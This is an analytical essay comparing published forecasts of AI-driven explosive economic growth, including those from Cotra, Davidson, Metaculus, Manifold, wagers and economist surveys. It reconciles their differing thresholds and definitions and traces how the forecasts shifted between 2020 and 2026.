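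Growth might also rise without an identifiable new invention. The economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last. Davidson reports that in Hanson's preferred model, the world is still moving into its current mode, and growth eventually reaches about 12% a year. That would exceed a 6% threshold but not a 15% one. Hanson published the model in 2000, and world growth has not risen since.

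### Disasters that hide a transformation

A disaster can also cause the opposite error by hiding AI's effect on growth. If AI would have raised output by 30% in a year but a war destroys a fifth of production, measured growth is only 4% (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). The software could still meet Cotra's definition, which doesn't depend on measured growth, but a growth question would resolve as it would in an ordinary year.

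Peak clauses make this error more likely. Suppose that war cuts output by 30% and AI then raises it by 80% in one year. Output ends up only 26% above its old peak, so a question with a 30% threshold resolves "no" unless rapid growth continues. A full recovery without AI would have produced 43% growth, so the clause correctly excludes the rebound, but it also requires new growth to make up for the war's damage before any of it counts. If AI instead raised output by 40% a year, output would be just below the old peak after one year and 37% above it after two, so the clause would delay a "yes" by a year.

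The same disaster could also change when AI arrives. Hadshar reports that forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought war might slow AI development or start an arms race that accelerated it. They also mentioned recessions and catastrophes that interrupt research. A forecaster therefore can't just estimate when advanced AI will arrive and subtract a fixed allowance for disasters.

Some questions settle the same way after a boom or a disaster. The page for Manifold's *Will the global GDP growth rate for 2025 fall below 2.5%?* lists a market on whether world output will rise or fall by at least 10% in one of the next 15 years, priced at 54%. A severe depression would settle it as "yes", so the price alone is weak evidence about growth.

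### The share of a forecast that other causes could explain

A single year of 6% growth is almost useless as a sign of transformative AI, because world output grew faster than that in 1964 and 2021 without it. For the other thresholds, dividing the probability of reaching the threshold through other causes by the total forecast probability gives a rough estimate of how much of the forecast is due to those causes.

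The Metaculus median implies a 50% chance that ten-year average growth will exceed 6% by the end of 2052. A worldwide catch-up boom looks unlikely. Davidson cites a 2018 survey in which every expert was at least 90% confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5% to 2100. A single decade could be faster, so 2% is a reasonable guess for the chance of a boom. Metaculus users also gave a 4.6% chance that output in 2047 would be below half of today's level. If about a fifth of such collapses led to a quick recovery, that would add about one percentage point to the 2%.

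Davidson's central estimate implies a 1.1% chance (0.55 × 0.02) that world output grows 30% in some year by 2100 without sufficiently advanced AI. Growth of 15% is easier to reach, so the table uses an assumed 1.5% for it, with a lower alternative for superforecasters, who may doubt fast growth from any cause.

| Event | Whole forecast | Assumed chance through other causes | Share of the forecast |
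|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average above 6% by the end of 2052 | 50% (Metaculus) | 3% | 6% |
| 15% year by 2100 | 25% (AI experts in the tournament) | 1.5% | 6% |
| 15% year by 2100 | 2.75% (superforecasters) | 0.5–1.5% | 18–55% |
| 30% year by 2100 | 28% (Davidson) | 1.1% | 4% |

The share of a forecast that comes from events other than AI depends more on the size of the forecast than on the growth threshold. Someone who gives a 25% chance to a year of 15% growth must be thinking mainly of AI, but the superforecasters' 2.75% could come largely from other events. Their forecast is therefore even weaker support for AI-driven growth than it first appears.

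The assumed chances could easily be too low. Metaculus users gave about a 5% chance in *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) that output would first rise 25% above that of every earlier year more than 50 years before AGI arrives. Specialised AI might cause some of that growth, but the rest would need other causes. Using 5% as the chance of growth from other causes would raise their share of the AI experts' forecast from 6% to 20%.

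At the 30% threshold, disasters that prevent growth may matter more than growth from causes other than AI. A forecaster might give a 40% chance that AI would produce a year of 30% growth before 2050 in a peaceful world, and a 5% chance that war or catastrophe would prevent it. The risk of disaster then lowers the forecast by two percentage points, almost twice as much as Davidson's figures add for explosive growth without AI.

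## The probabilities side by side

Published forecasts differ in more than whether they count growth without AI, which makes them hard to compare. Two Metaculus questions, for example, both concern a year of 30% growth. *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at* (2020) covers the 15 years after such AI arrives and stands at 58%. *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product will* has a fixed deadline, is not conditional on AI arriving, and implies about 15%.

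The table lists the main forecasts. It leaves out runs of models such as GATE, which don't give a probability.

| Source | Date | Area | Threshold | Baseline | Deadline | Condition | Must AI be the cause? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | World | Tenfold faster growth (20–30% a year) | Current growth rate | 2050 | Firms use the software wherever it pays | Yes | About 50% |
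| Davidson | 2021 | World | 30% | Previous year | 2100 | None | Only for the lower bound | At least 10%; central estimate 25–30% |
| Davidson | 2021 | World | 30% | Previous year | 2100 | Sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time | No | 60% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | World | 30% | Earlier peak | 2100 | AI can do nearly all human work | No | 33–66% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | World | 15% | Earlier peak | 2100 | None | No | 2.75% |
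| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 2022 | World | 15% | Earlier peak | 2100 | None | No | 25% |
| Metaculus, growth after AI | October 2025 | World | 30% | Not in the title | 15 years after the AI | Human-level AI arrives | No | 58% |
| Metaculus, first 30% year | October 2025 | World | 30% | Earlier peak | December 2035; January 2055 | None | No | 25%; 50% |
| Metaculus, Caplan's bet | September 2025 | World | 30% | Earlier peak | 1 January 2043 | None | No | About 15% |
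| Kiely's question | October 2025 | World | Doubling in four years | Four years earlier | 2050 | None | No | 43% |
| Manifold | Mid-2025 | World | 30% | Earlier peak | 2035; 2043 | None | No | 25%; 45% |
| Barnett v. Caplan | 2023 | World | 30% | Earlier peak | 1 January 2043 | None | No | 20% (break-even) |
| Karnofsky v. Caplan | – | World | Output quadruples or halves | 2024 level | End of 2044 | None | No | 16.7% (break-even) |
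| MacAskill and others v. Moll and Ho | August 2026 | US, per person | 15% | Peak at least a year earlier | End of 2033 | None | No | 20% (break-even) |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | 2025–26 | US | Average above 10% a year | 2045 level | 2045–49 only | None | No | 0.9% |
| The same economists | 2025–26 | US | Average above 10% a year | 2045 level | 2045–49 only | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | No | 5.0% |

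### A 30% year before 2043

Four of these sources cover the same event, a year before 2043 in which world output is more than 30% above its earlier peak. The question about Caplan's bet implied about 15%, the wagers break even at 20%, and Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single* stood at 45%. Metaculus' question about the date of the first such year has no figure for 2043, but the probability must lie between its 25% for December 2035 and its 50% for January 2055. If the added 25 percentage points are spread evenly over those 19 years, the probability for 2043 is about 34%.

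The 20% is only a break-even point. Barnett may also have been counting on the energy clause in his wager with Sanders. His wager with Caplan covers only output, so it is better evidence of what he expected.

The two Metaculus figures contradict each other. The probability of a year of 30% growth in world output is 25% before the end of 2035 but 15% before 2043. Any such year before the end of 2035 also falls before 2043, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. Using the 34% estimate for 2035 instead of 25% widens the gap from 10 to about 19 percentage points.

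The rule that cancels Caplan's bet if either man dies can only inflate the 15%, so it makes the contradiction worse. Timing explains little of the contradiction, because the readings are about a month apart.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that different people answered the two questions. The question about Caplan had 43 forecasters and the date question had 114. Even if all 43 answered both, the half who gave fast growth a 15% chance or less would be only about 22 people, fewer than a fifth of those who answered the date question. Each forecaster could therefore be consistent even though the two group forecasts conflict. The people who answered the Caplan question also broadly agreed with one another. In an earlier reading, from late 2024, the middle half of their forecasts gave Caplan between an 80% and a 91% chance of winning.

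The form of the answer may also affect the probabilities. A user who enters a wide curve over many decades puts some probability on the next ten years, even without thinking about those years separately. A user who forecasts Caplan's chances enters one number and may think mainly about how unusual 30% growth would be.

Another Metaculus question also gives a lower probability than the date question. In November 2025 users put the upper quartile for the fastest growth in any year this century at 30.1%, according to the related questions listed with Barnett's question about 2030. That implies about a 25% chance of a 30% year by 2100, half the chance the date question gives by January 2055. The wording again makes the conflict worse, because this question measures growth from the previous year, which is at least as high as the growth from an earlier peak that the date question measures.

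Metaculus' growth questions therefore fall into two groups. Spreading the date question's probability evenly gives about 43% by 2050, the same as the forecast for a four-year doubling by then. The questions about Caplan's bet and the century's fastest year imply much lower chances. Metaculus lists the doubling question under both economics and artificial intelligence, but lists the fastest-year question only under economics, so the two may attract different readers. That would explain part of the split, although the site doesn't show who answered which question.

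Manifold's prices conflicted too. In July 2025 Manifold gave a 28% chance that world growth would exceed 21% in some year by 2100, below its 45% for a 30% year before 2043. A trader who bought "yes" on the first question for 0.28 mana and "no" on the second for 0.55 would have been certain to collect at least one mana, since a 30% year is also a year above 21%. The profit would have been at least 0.17 mana on 0.83, but the trader might have had to wait until 2043 for it, so the guaranteed return was only about 1.1% a year. By February 2026 Manifold's price for growth above 21% was 58%, which no longer conflicted with the 45%.

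### Converting thresholds and areas

A forecast for one growth event sometimes sets a limit on the forecast for another. World output can't double in four years without growing at least 18.9% in one of them, so the 43% forecast for such a doubling before 2050 implies at least a 43% chance of a year with that much growth by then. Leaving aside recovery from a collapse, it also implies at least a 43% chance of a year with 15% growth, which superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.75% chance of happening by 2100. Differences in wording can't explain the gap, because the tournament's event required less growth and had 50 more years to happen.

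The 43% doesn't limit the chance of a 30% year in the same way, since either event can happen without the other. After a single 30% year, growth in the other three years would still have to average 15.4% for output to double in four. A forecaster who expects growth to rise gradually should find the doubling more likely than the 30% year, while one who expects a short burst should find it less likely.

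Converting between the United States and the world requires an assumption about growth elsewhere. Gallup puts the American share of world output at roughly 26%, measured at market exchange rates. If American output grew by 30% and the rest of the world's by 3%, world growth would be

0.26 × 30% + 0.74 × 3% = 10%

MacAskill's side would easily win the 2026 wager in a year like that, but growth would be only a third of the way to Barnett's threshold. The wager requires growth of about 15% in the United States, which would raise world growth only to about 6%, less than in 2021.

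If world output grew by 30% in a year, American output would almost certainly grow very fast too. If American output grew by just under 15%, output in the rest of the world would have to grow by about 35%. So anyone who gives some probability to 30% world growth in a year by the end of 2033 should usually give at least as much to American growth of 15% or more.

In mid-2025, Manifold traders gave a 25% chance to a year of 30% world growth before 2035, according to *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single*. If the annual risk is constant, this implies about a 23% chance by the end of 2033. The American event is easier to meet, so a trader who believed that price should think MacAskill's side of the wager is a good deal at 20%, unless something changed their mind before August 2026.

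The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues should prefer Moll's side, at least for the first few years. If output grew 15% in one year and 2.5% in each of the other four, the five-year average would be 4.9%. The median economist gave a 10% chance to an average above 4.0% for 2025–29. The survey has no comparable forecast for 2030–33, which makes up most of the wager's remaining time.

### Supplying the missing probability

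The table multiplies the conditional forecasts by a range of probabilities for their conditions, ignoring growth that happens without the AI.

| Chance that the condition is met | Davidson (60%) | Metaculus (58%) | Erdil and Besiroglu (33–66%) | Economists, average above 10% (5.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 15% | 8–17% | 1% |
| 45% | 27% | 26% | 15–30% | 2% |
| 75% | 45% | 44% | 25–50% | 4% |
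| 95% | 57% | 55% | 31–63% | 5% |

Davidson's condition is AI that can do any remote job, which is easier to build than Erdil and Besiroglu's AI that can do nearly all work, so a forecaster might use the 75% row for Davidson and the 45% row for Erdil and Besiroglu. The first two columns run from 15% to over 50%, which covers almost the whole range of unconditional forecasts by people who take explosive growth seriously. Much of the disagreement among them could therefore come from different views on when the AI will arrive. The economists' figure stays at or below 5% even if rapid progress is certain.

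Metaculus users' median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was May 2042 in one reading, listed beside Kiely's question, and December 2040 in another. Either date implies a slightly more than 50% chance that it arrives by the start of 2043. If transformative and human-level AI mean the same thing, multiplying that chance by 58% gives about a 30% chance that the AI arrives by then and is followed by a year in which world output grows 30%.

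That 30% is too high for a deadline of 2043, because the 58% allows 15 years for the growth to appear. In January 2025, users of Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021) put the median delay between AGI and output 25% above its earlier peak at about four years, so AI that arrived in 2041 would often be too late. But the calculation also leaves out growth that comes before the AI, which users gave a substantial chance. The result is still closer to the 34% from the date question than to the 15% from the question about Caplan.

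### Wording and real disagreement

The largest gap is between economists and the people who forecast explosive growth. Economists gave a 0.9% chance that American growth would average above 10% in the late 2040s, while Manifold's traders gave a 45% chance that world output would grow 30% in a single year before 2043. Part of this 44-point gap comes from how the questions are worded, but making them more alike doesn't always narrow it.

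The gap widens when both forecasts assume very capable AI. The economists' figure rises to 5.0%, while the comparable Metaculus figure is 58%, a difference of 53 points. Doubts about whether such AI will arrive therefore can't explain why the economists' numbers are so low.

The choice of country doesn't explain the gap either. Fast growth is easier to achieve in the United States alone than worldwide, so the economists would probably give an even lower probability for the world.

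A year of 30% growth would probably be enough to meet the economists' threshold, which is average growth of 10% over five years. Output has to rise by 61% over the five years, so with one 30% year, the other four need to average only 5.5%, which is likely in the middle of an AI boom. An isolated 30% year would not be enough. Five years of 12% growth would also meet the threshold, without any year reaching 30%.

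The survey's gap between 2030 and 2045 matters more. Suppose a boom caused by rapid progress would last five years and was equally likely to fill any of the four five-year periods between 2030 and 2050. The chance of a boom at some point in those 20 years would then be 20%, four times the chance for the last period alone. This correction is generous to the wording explanation, and it removes 15 of the 53 points.

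The remaining 38 points partly reflect different definitions of the AI. In the survey's rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most tasks, while Erdil and Besiroglu assume that it can do nearly all of them. That difference would matter to an economist who worries about bottlenecks, but nobody has measured its effect on the forecasts. Wording and definitions would account for two thirds of the full gap only if this effect doubled the economists' figure again, from 20% to 40%.

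By a rough estimate, wording explains a quarter to a half of the gap, and disagreement about what capable AI does to an economy explains the rest. This split depends on the hypothetical boom above, but the economists' own percentiles support the existence of that disagreement without any fitted curve. Even with rapid progress, at least three quarters of the economists gave no more than a 10% chance that growth would average above 10% in the late 2040s. Nearly half of the AI experts gave a higher chance than that.

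The disagreement is not simply between economists and people who work on AI. On exactly the same question, the AI experts in the survey gave a probability only about five points higher than the economists' 5.0%. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered an abridged version of the survey in February 2026, and Karger and colleagues compare the results:

| Medians | Economists, main survey | Economists, panel | AI experts, panel |
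|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 10% | 20% | 23% |
| Growth in 2025–29, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth in 2045–49, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Growth in 2045–49, rapid progress | 3.5% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

The panel's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely as the economists in the main survey did, but their growth forecasts were almost the same. The panel's AI experts expected faster growth under rapid progress, though still far below 30%. Most of the remaining gap is therefore between survey respondents of every kind and a smaller group who write about explosive growth or choose to forecast it online. The survey's respondents may have given lower forecasts because it showed them a chart of past growth. But the superforecasters of 2022 still gave less than a 3% chance of 15% growth in a single year by 2100, on a question that was not conditional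 on AI progress.

In a written answer to the survey, one superforecaster expected AGI far beyond human ability by 2035, and fusion power and cheap automation of practically any task by 2050. Even so, they forecast growth of only 8% a year for the late 2040s, or 10.4% under rapid progress.

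## How the probabilities moved between 2020 and 2026

Few forecasters have published more than one probability of very fast growth, so it is hard to tell whether recent progress in AI has changed their minds. Cotra, who revised her forecast in 2022, is an exception. Copies of Metaculus pages from 2024 to 2026 show how several community predictions moved.

### Cotra's revision in August 2022

Cotra published a new personal forecast two years after she finished most of her report on biological anchors.

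| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Probability by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Year the probability reaches 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| Year it reaches 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Year it reaches 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Her main reason was that she had lowered her threshold for how capable a model had to be. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because it would soon help to build the more capable one.

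The lower bar also made training look cheaper. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills quickly, which would require training with a horizon of several hours. A model that automates AI research might not need that ability. She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that enlarging language models to about the size of a brain would be enough, with a horizon of about one second. Cutting the horizon from an hour to a second makes the training run 3,600 times smaller. If better hardware and algorithms together halve the cost every 15 months, the smaller run becomes affordable about 15 years sooner.

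Cotra also corrected an error in her estimate of computing prices, since a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computing as she had assumed. By the same arithmetic, this correction makes her forecast about four years earlier. She expected profitable AI products to attract more money into research, and AI systems to do some of that research. Models had continued to improve as they got larger, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

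Some evidence pointed to later dates. New research suggested that training data should grow in proportion to a model's parameters, whereas Cotra had assumed it should grow with the number of parameters raised to the 0.8 power. A brain-sized model would therefore need more data than she had estimated. She was also surprised that companies had made so little commercial use of language models.

The new forecast gives transformative AI almost a 4% chance of arriving in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year in the following decade. Readers found the drop surprisingly steep. Cotra replied that spending on training was rising quickly from a low level and couldn't keep up that pace for decades, though she wasn't sure that this justified her exact numbers. She called them volatile and said she felt pressure both against a large revision, which would make her earlier view look unreasonable,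 and toward one, because most of her friends already expected transformative AI soon.

### Separating belief, definition and time

A published probability can change because the forecaster has learned something, the event has a new definition, or time has passed. Cotra's figures can be used to estimate each effect.

Time is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that 2036 arrives without transformative AI and Cotra has learned nothing else since 2020. Her probability for 2050 should then be

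(0.50 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 41%

In 2020 Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving in the next 16 years and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. If it hasn't arrived by 2036, the same beliefs would then imply a 41% chance of it arriving by 2050. Her forecast for that fixed deadline would have fallen from 50% to 41%, but her forecast for the near future would have risen, from 15% for the next 16 years to 41% for the next 14. Anyone who compared only the 15% and the 41% might conclude that she had become much more confident, although her view of how AI develops hadn't changed.

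The same calculation with her 2022 figures gives a similar result, 38% (0.25 / 0.65). Her revision therefore moved probability into the years before 2036 without making her more confident about the years after.

Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose 20 percentage points, from 15% to 35%. Part of the change is the effect of time. If in 2020 she gave a 1% chance to transformative AI by August 2022, its failure to arrive would lower her 15% to about 14%. The effect of belief is the difference between that 14% and the probability she would have given in 2022 to the event she had pictured in 2020. The rest comes from the lower bar for what counts as transformative AI.

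Cotra didn't publish a 2022 probability for the event as she first pictured it, but one of her examples suggests a way to estimate it. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made AI research ten times as fast would cut that to one year. The event she had in mind in 2020 would then come a year after the one she had in mind in 2022. Her 2022 forecast rises by about 3.3 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2036, so each year of delay takes about 3.3 points off the probability that the event happens by 2036.

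| Speed-up of AI research | Delay between the two events | Due to the lower bar | Due to changed beliefs | Due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 year | +3 points | +18 points | −1 point |
| 4 times | 2.5 years | +8 points | +13 points | −1 point |
| 2 times | 5 years | +17 points | +4 points | −1 point |

If Cotra is right about the speed-up, most of her revision was a real change of mind, but if progress only doubles, most of it came from the lower bar. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviews the evidence from 2026 in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and says that replacing all of an AI company's staff with AI might double its progress or multiply it by 20. He says the gain could be as small as a doubling because research might still have to wait for the computing that experiments need.

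Cotra herself calculated that what she had learned since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. She got this by dividing the new odds by the old ones:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

This treats the event as unchanged. The ratio is about 2.8 if the two events are a year apart and about 1.4 if they are five years apart.

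### Cotra's forecasts in 2026

Cotra's formal definition of transformative AI in 2020 was based on growth, and the lower bar she set in 2022 still reflected her view of which software would be enough to cause that growth. Her 2026 forecasts are about what AI can do, and most of them don't mention output.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published probabilities for the end of that year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She gave 5% to AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field, and 2.5% to "self-sufficient" AI, which could maintain itself and keep growing in number if all humans died. Any of these could happen in a year when world output grows by 3%.

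Cotra's 10% implies a considerable change of mind, even though it matches her 2022 forecast for 2026. If the earlier 10% was spread evenly from August 2022 to the end of 2026, only about 2% would have remained by January 2026. She gave about five times that probability to an event that was, if anything, harder to achieve. The comparison is rough, because her 2022 figure for 2026 was approximate and does not fit well with the 15% she gave for 2030.

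An interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026 provides better evidence. Cotra said that AI would probably surpass the best human experts at every remote task in the early 2030s. In 2022, her median for a less demanding event was 2040. The harder event includes the easier one, so it can't come first. Her forecast must therefore have moved earlier by most of a decade, and the difference between the two dates understates the shift because the later date is for a less demanding event.

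Cotra also saw "a pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. She was describing how different the world would look, and gave no growth rate or numerical probability. World output has grown tens of thousands of times since about 10,000 BCE, and repeating that by 2050 would take growth of roughly 50–60% a year.

Later in the year, Planned Obsolescence described stages of automation that show how much a forecast's date depends on the event chosen. AI is "adequate" in an industry when it can make some progress there without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise productivity. In AI research, Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year.

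Cotra applied the same stages to the production of AI, which includes chip factories, their equipment and power stations. These later stages are closer to what growth theory requires, because output can be used to multiply AI that produces more AI without human labour. She wrote that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median time until it arrives.

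### Metaculus and Manifold since 2024

Several growth questions on Metaculus barely moved between 2024 and 2026.

| Metaculus question | September 2024 | December 2024 to early 2025 | September to October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30% growth in one of the 15 years after human-level AI | 57% | – | 58% | – |
| Years from AGI to output 25% above any earlier year | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
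| A four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling | – | 57% | 57% | – |
| Caplan loses his bet on a 30% year by 2043 | – | 15% | 15% | – |
| Output doubles within four years, before 2050 | 34% | 34% | 43% | – |
| First year with output above 130% of its earlier peak | March 2051 | – | January 2055 | – |

The probability on the first question reached 60%, when Metaculus listed 171 forecasters, and then returned almost to its starting value. The 2026 probability on the second question comes from 69 Metaculus forecasters, up from 63 in early 2025.

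The two forecasts that did change moved in opposite directions. The probability of a four-year doubling rose by nine points, which suggests that users had come to expect fast growth sooner. Yet the median date for the first year of 30% growth moved almost four years later. A few users could hold both views if they had come to expect steadier acceleration, but so few people were involved that neither change is good evidence of a trend. The median forecast for the fastest growth in any year this century hardly changed between early 2025 and August 2026, so it doesn't show a trend either.

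Forecast dates for AGI moved much further over a longer period. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median date for a weak form of human-like AI was about 25 years earlier than in early 2020. In March 2026, about 1,800 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of August 2032 for the first general AI system, a more demanding event. Because the growth readings begin in September 2024, they can't show whether growth forecasts also rose during the early 2020s, when much of this shift happened.

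Manifold's prices moved more, but not all in the same direction. The price for world growth above 21% in some year this century doubled between July 2025 and February 2026. Over the same months, the price for average growth above 7% around 2030 fell from 44% to 35%, and the price for world output doubling in five years stayed at 9%, according to the related questions that Manifold listed. Traders may now expect a larger acceleration that starts later. So little mana was staked that a few trades could also explain all of these changes.

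### Restated odds from other forecasters

Epoch AI's researchers have changed their view of growth but haven't given a new probability. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. In June 2025 Potlogea and Ho wrote that explosive growth "may occur in a wider range of scenarios than we'd previously anticipated". Bottlenecks had slowed growth in the GATE model less than they expected.

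That describes how many of GATE's settings produce explosive growth, and it raises the probability only to the extent that those settings are realistic. Potlogea and Ho also stressed that some AI researchers consider GATE too conservative, because it leaves out AI systems that rapidly improve their own software.

In 2021, Davidson gave at least a 10% chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century. He doesn't appear to have restated his probability since, though Coefficient Giving still publishes that figure. The terms of the wager between Karnofsky and Caplan give a break-even point for a different event, so they don't show how Karnofsky's view has changed. Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from economists, but there are no earlier ones in the same form to compare them with.

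Forecasts about AI's abilities have changed several times in 2026. The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes forecasts of AI progress, predicts when an AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts the full automation of AI research. Cotra predicted the "time horizon" that the best AI would have at the end of 2026. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

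| Forecaster | Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI matters more to a company than its software engineers | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | About 15% | Just under 30% |
| Cotra | Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Over 100 hours |

Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year within three months, though part of the change came from a new version of the time-horizon data. Cotra changed her January forecast after about a month. One new model had already reached an estimated time horizon of 12 hours in February, and Planned Obsolescence called the forecast "much too conservative".

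By July, Wiblin expected AGI about a year sooner than he had before, and he thought this shift was typical of people who follow the subject closely. He cited useful AI agents, fast-growing revenue and signs that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. He also quoted Christiano, who wrote in March that AI had reached about the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines and that a fairly fast takeoff might start very soon. In that statement, Christiano gave no probability for either doubling in his test of takeoff speed.

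Some people who study AI expect it later. In a post for Epoch AI, Erdil gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for a demanding event, in which AI outperforms professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

### Why growth forecasts moved less

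Some growth forecasts needn't change when AGI seems closer. The 58% on Metaculus is conditional on human-level AI, so it can stay the same whether that AI is expected in 2032 or 2050. The same applies to forecasts of the gap between AGI and fast growth. Only forecasts with a fixed date, such as those for Caplan's bet or a doubling by 2050, should rise automatically.

How much they should rise depends on what the forecaster expects AI to do to the economy. Ignoring growth without AI,

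change in P(growth) = P(growth, given AI) × change in P(AI)

If new evidence raises the chance of AGI by 2040 from 40% to 60%, someone who gives a 58% chance to fast growth after AGI should raise their probability of fast growth by about 12 percentage points, while someone who gives it a 5% chance should raise theirs by only one point. An economist who believes in strong bottlenecks can therefore accept much earlier dates for AGI and leave their growth forecast almost unchanged.

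Cotra described the reasoning behind such a view in the 80,000 Hours interview. Electricity, television and computers all arrived without visibly raising growth in the leading economies above 2% a year. Many economists conclude that new technology is what keeps growth at 2%, and they expect AI to do the same. They also point out that past predictions of a boom from new technology have often been wrong. People who expect explosive growth think sceptics wrongly assume that bottlenecks will hold growth down, when each bottleneck, examined individually, leaves room for growth well above 10%. Evidence that AI is improving doesn't show which side is right.

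Physical work is one such bottleneck. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra discusses self-sufficient AI with the journalist Timothy Lee. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI became smart enough within ten years, but he doubts there would be enough robots for it to use. Cotra thinks the robots' limited intelligence is the bigger obstacle, and that many robot bodies might be available once AI could operate them. If Lee is right, a forecaster could correctly predict rapid AI progress and still see ordinary economic growth for years.

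Forecasters have also learned little from growth data. According to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for combined revenue of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. That is about 0.2% of world output. Both sides would expect world growth of about 3% at this stage, so a figure near that shouldn't change anyone's mind. Benchmarks, in contrast, provide new evidence every few weeks.

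A less interesting explanation is that few people return to old growth questions. The question about which doubling comes first had 221 forecasters on Metaculus in December 2024 and 222 the following autumn. Forecasters who entered a number years ago and never came back still count towards the median. But inattention can't explain everything, because some users did revise their forecasts for a four-year doubling. The Metaculus question about Caplan's bet also gained six forecasters between December 2024 and September 2025 but stayed at 85%, so the newcomers probably agreed with the earlier group.

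Economists on the expert panel gave higher odds of rapid AI progress, but this hardly raised their growth forecasts. Bottlenecks are the better explanation, because the economists gave new forecasts in February 2026, which rules out old answers as the reason.

Neglect probably matters more on Metaculus, where users do expect fast growth to follow AGI. Adding their median gap of 3.4 years to August 2032 gives a date around the end of 2035 for output 25% above its earlier peak. Their median for a year of 30% growth is 19 years later. Medians don't add exactly, the thresholds differ slightly, and far more people answered the question about AGI, but if the same users answered both questions again, the two dates would probably be much closer together.
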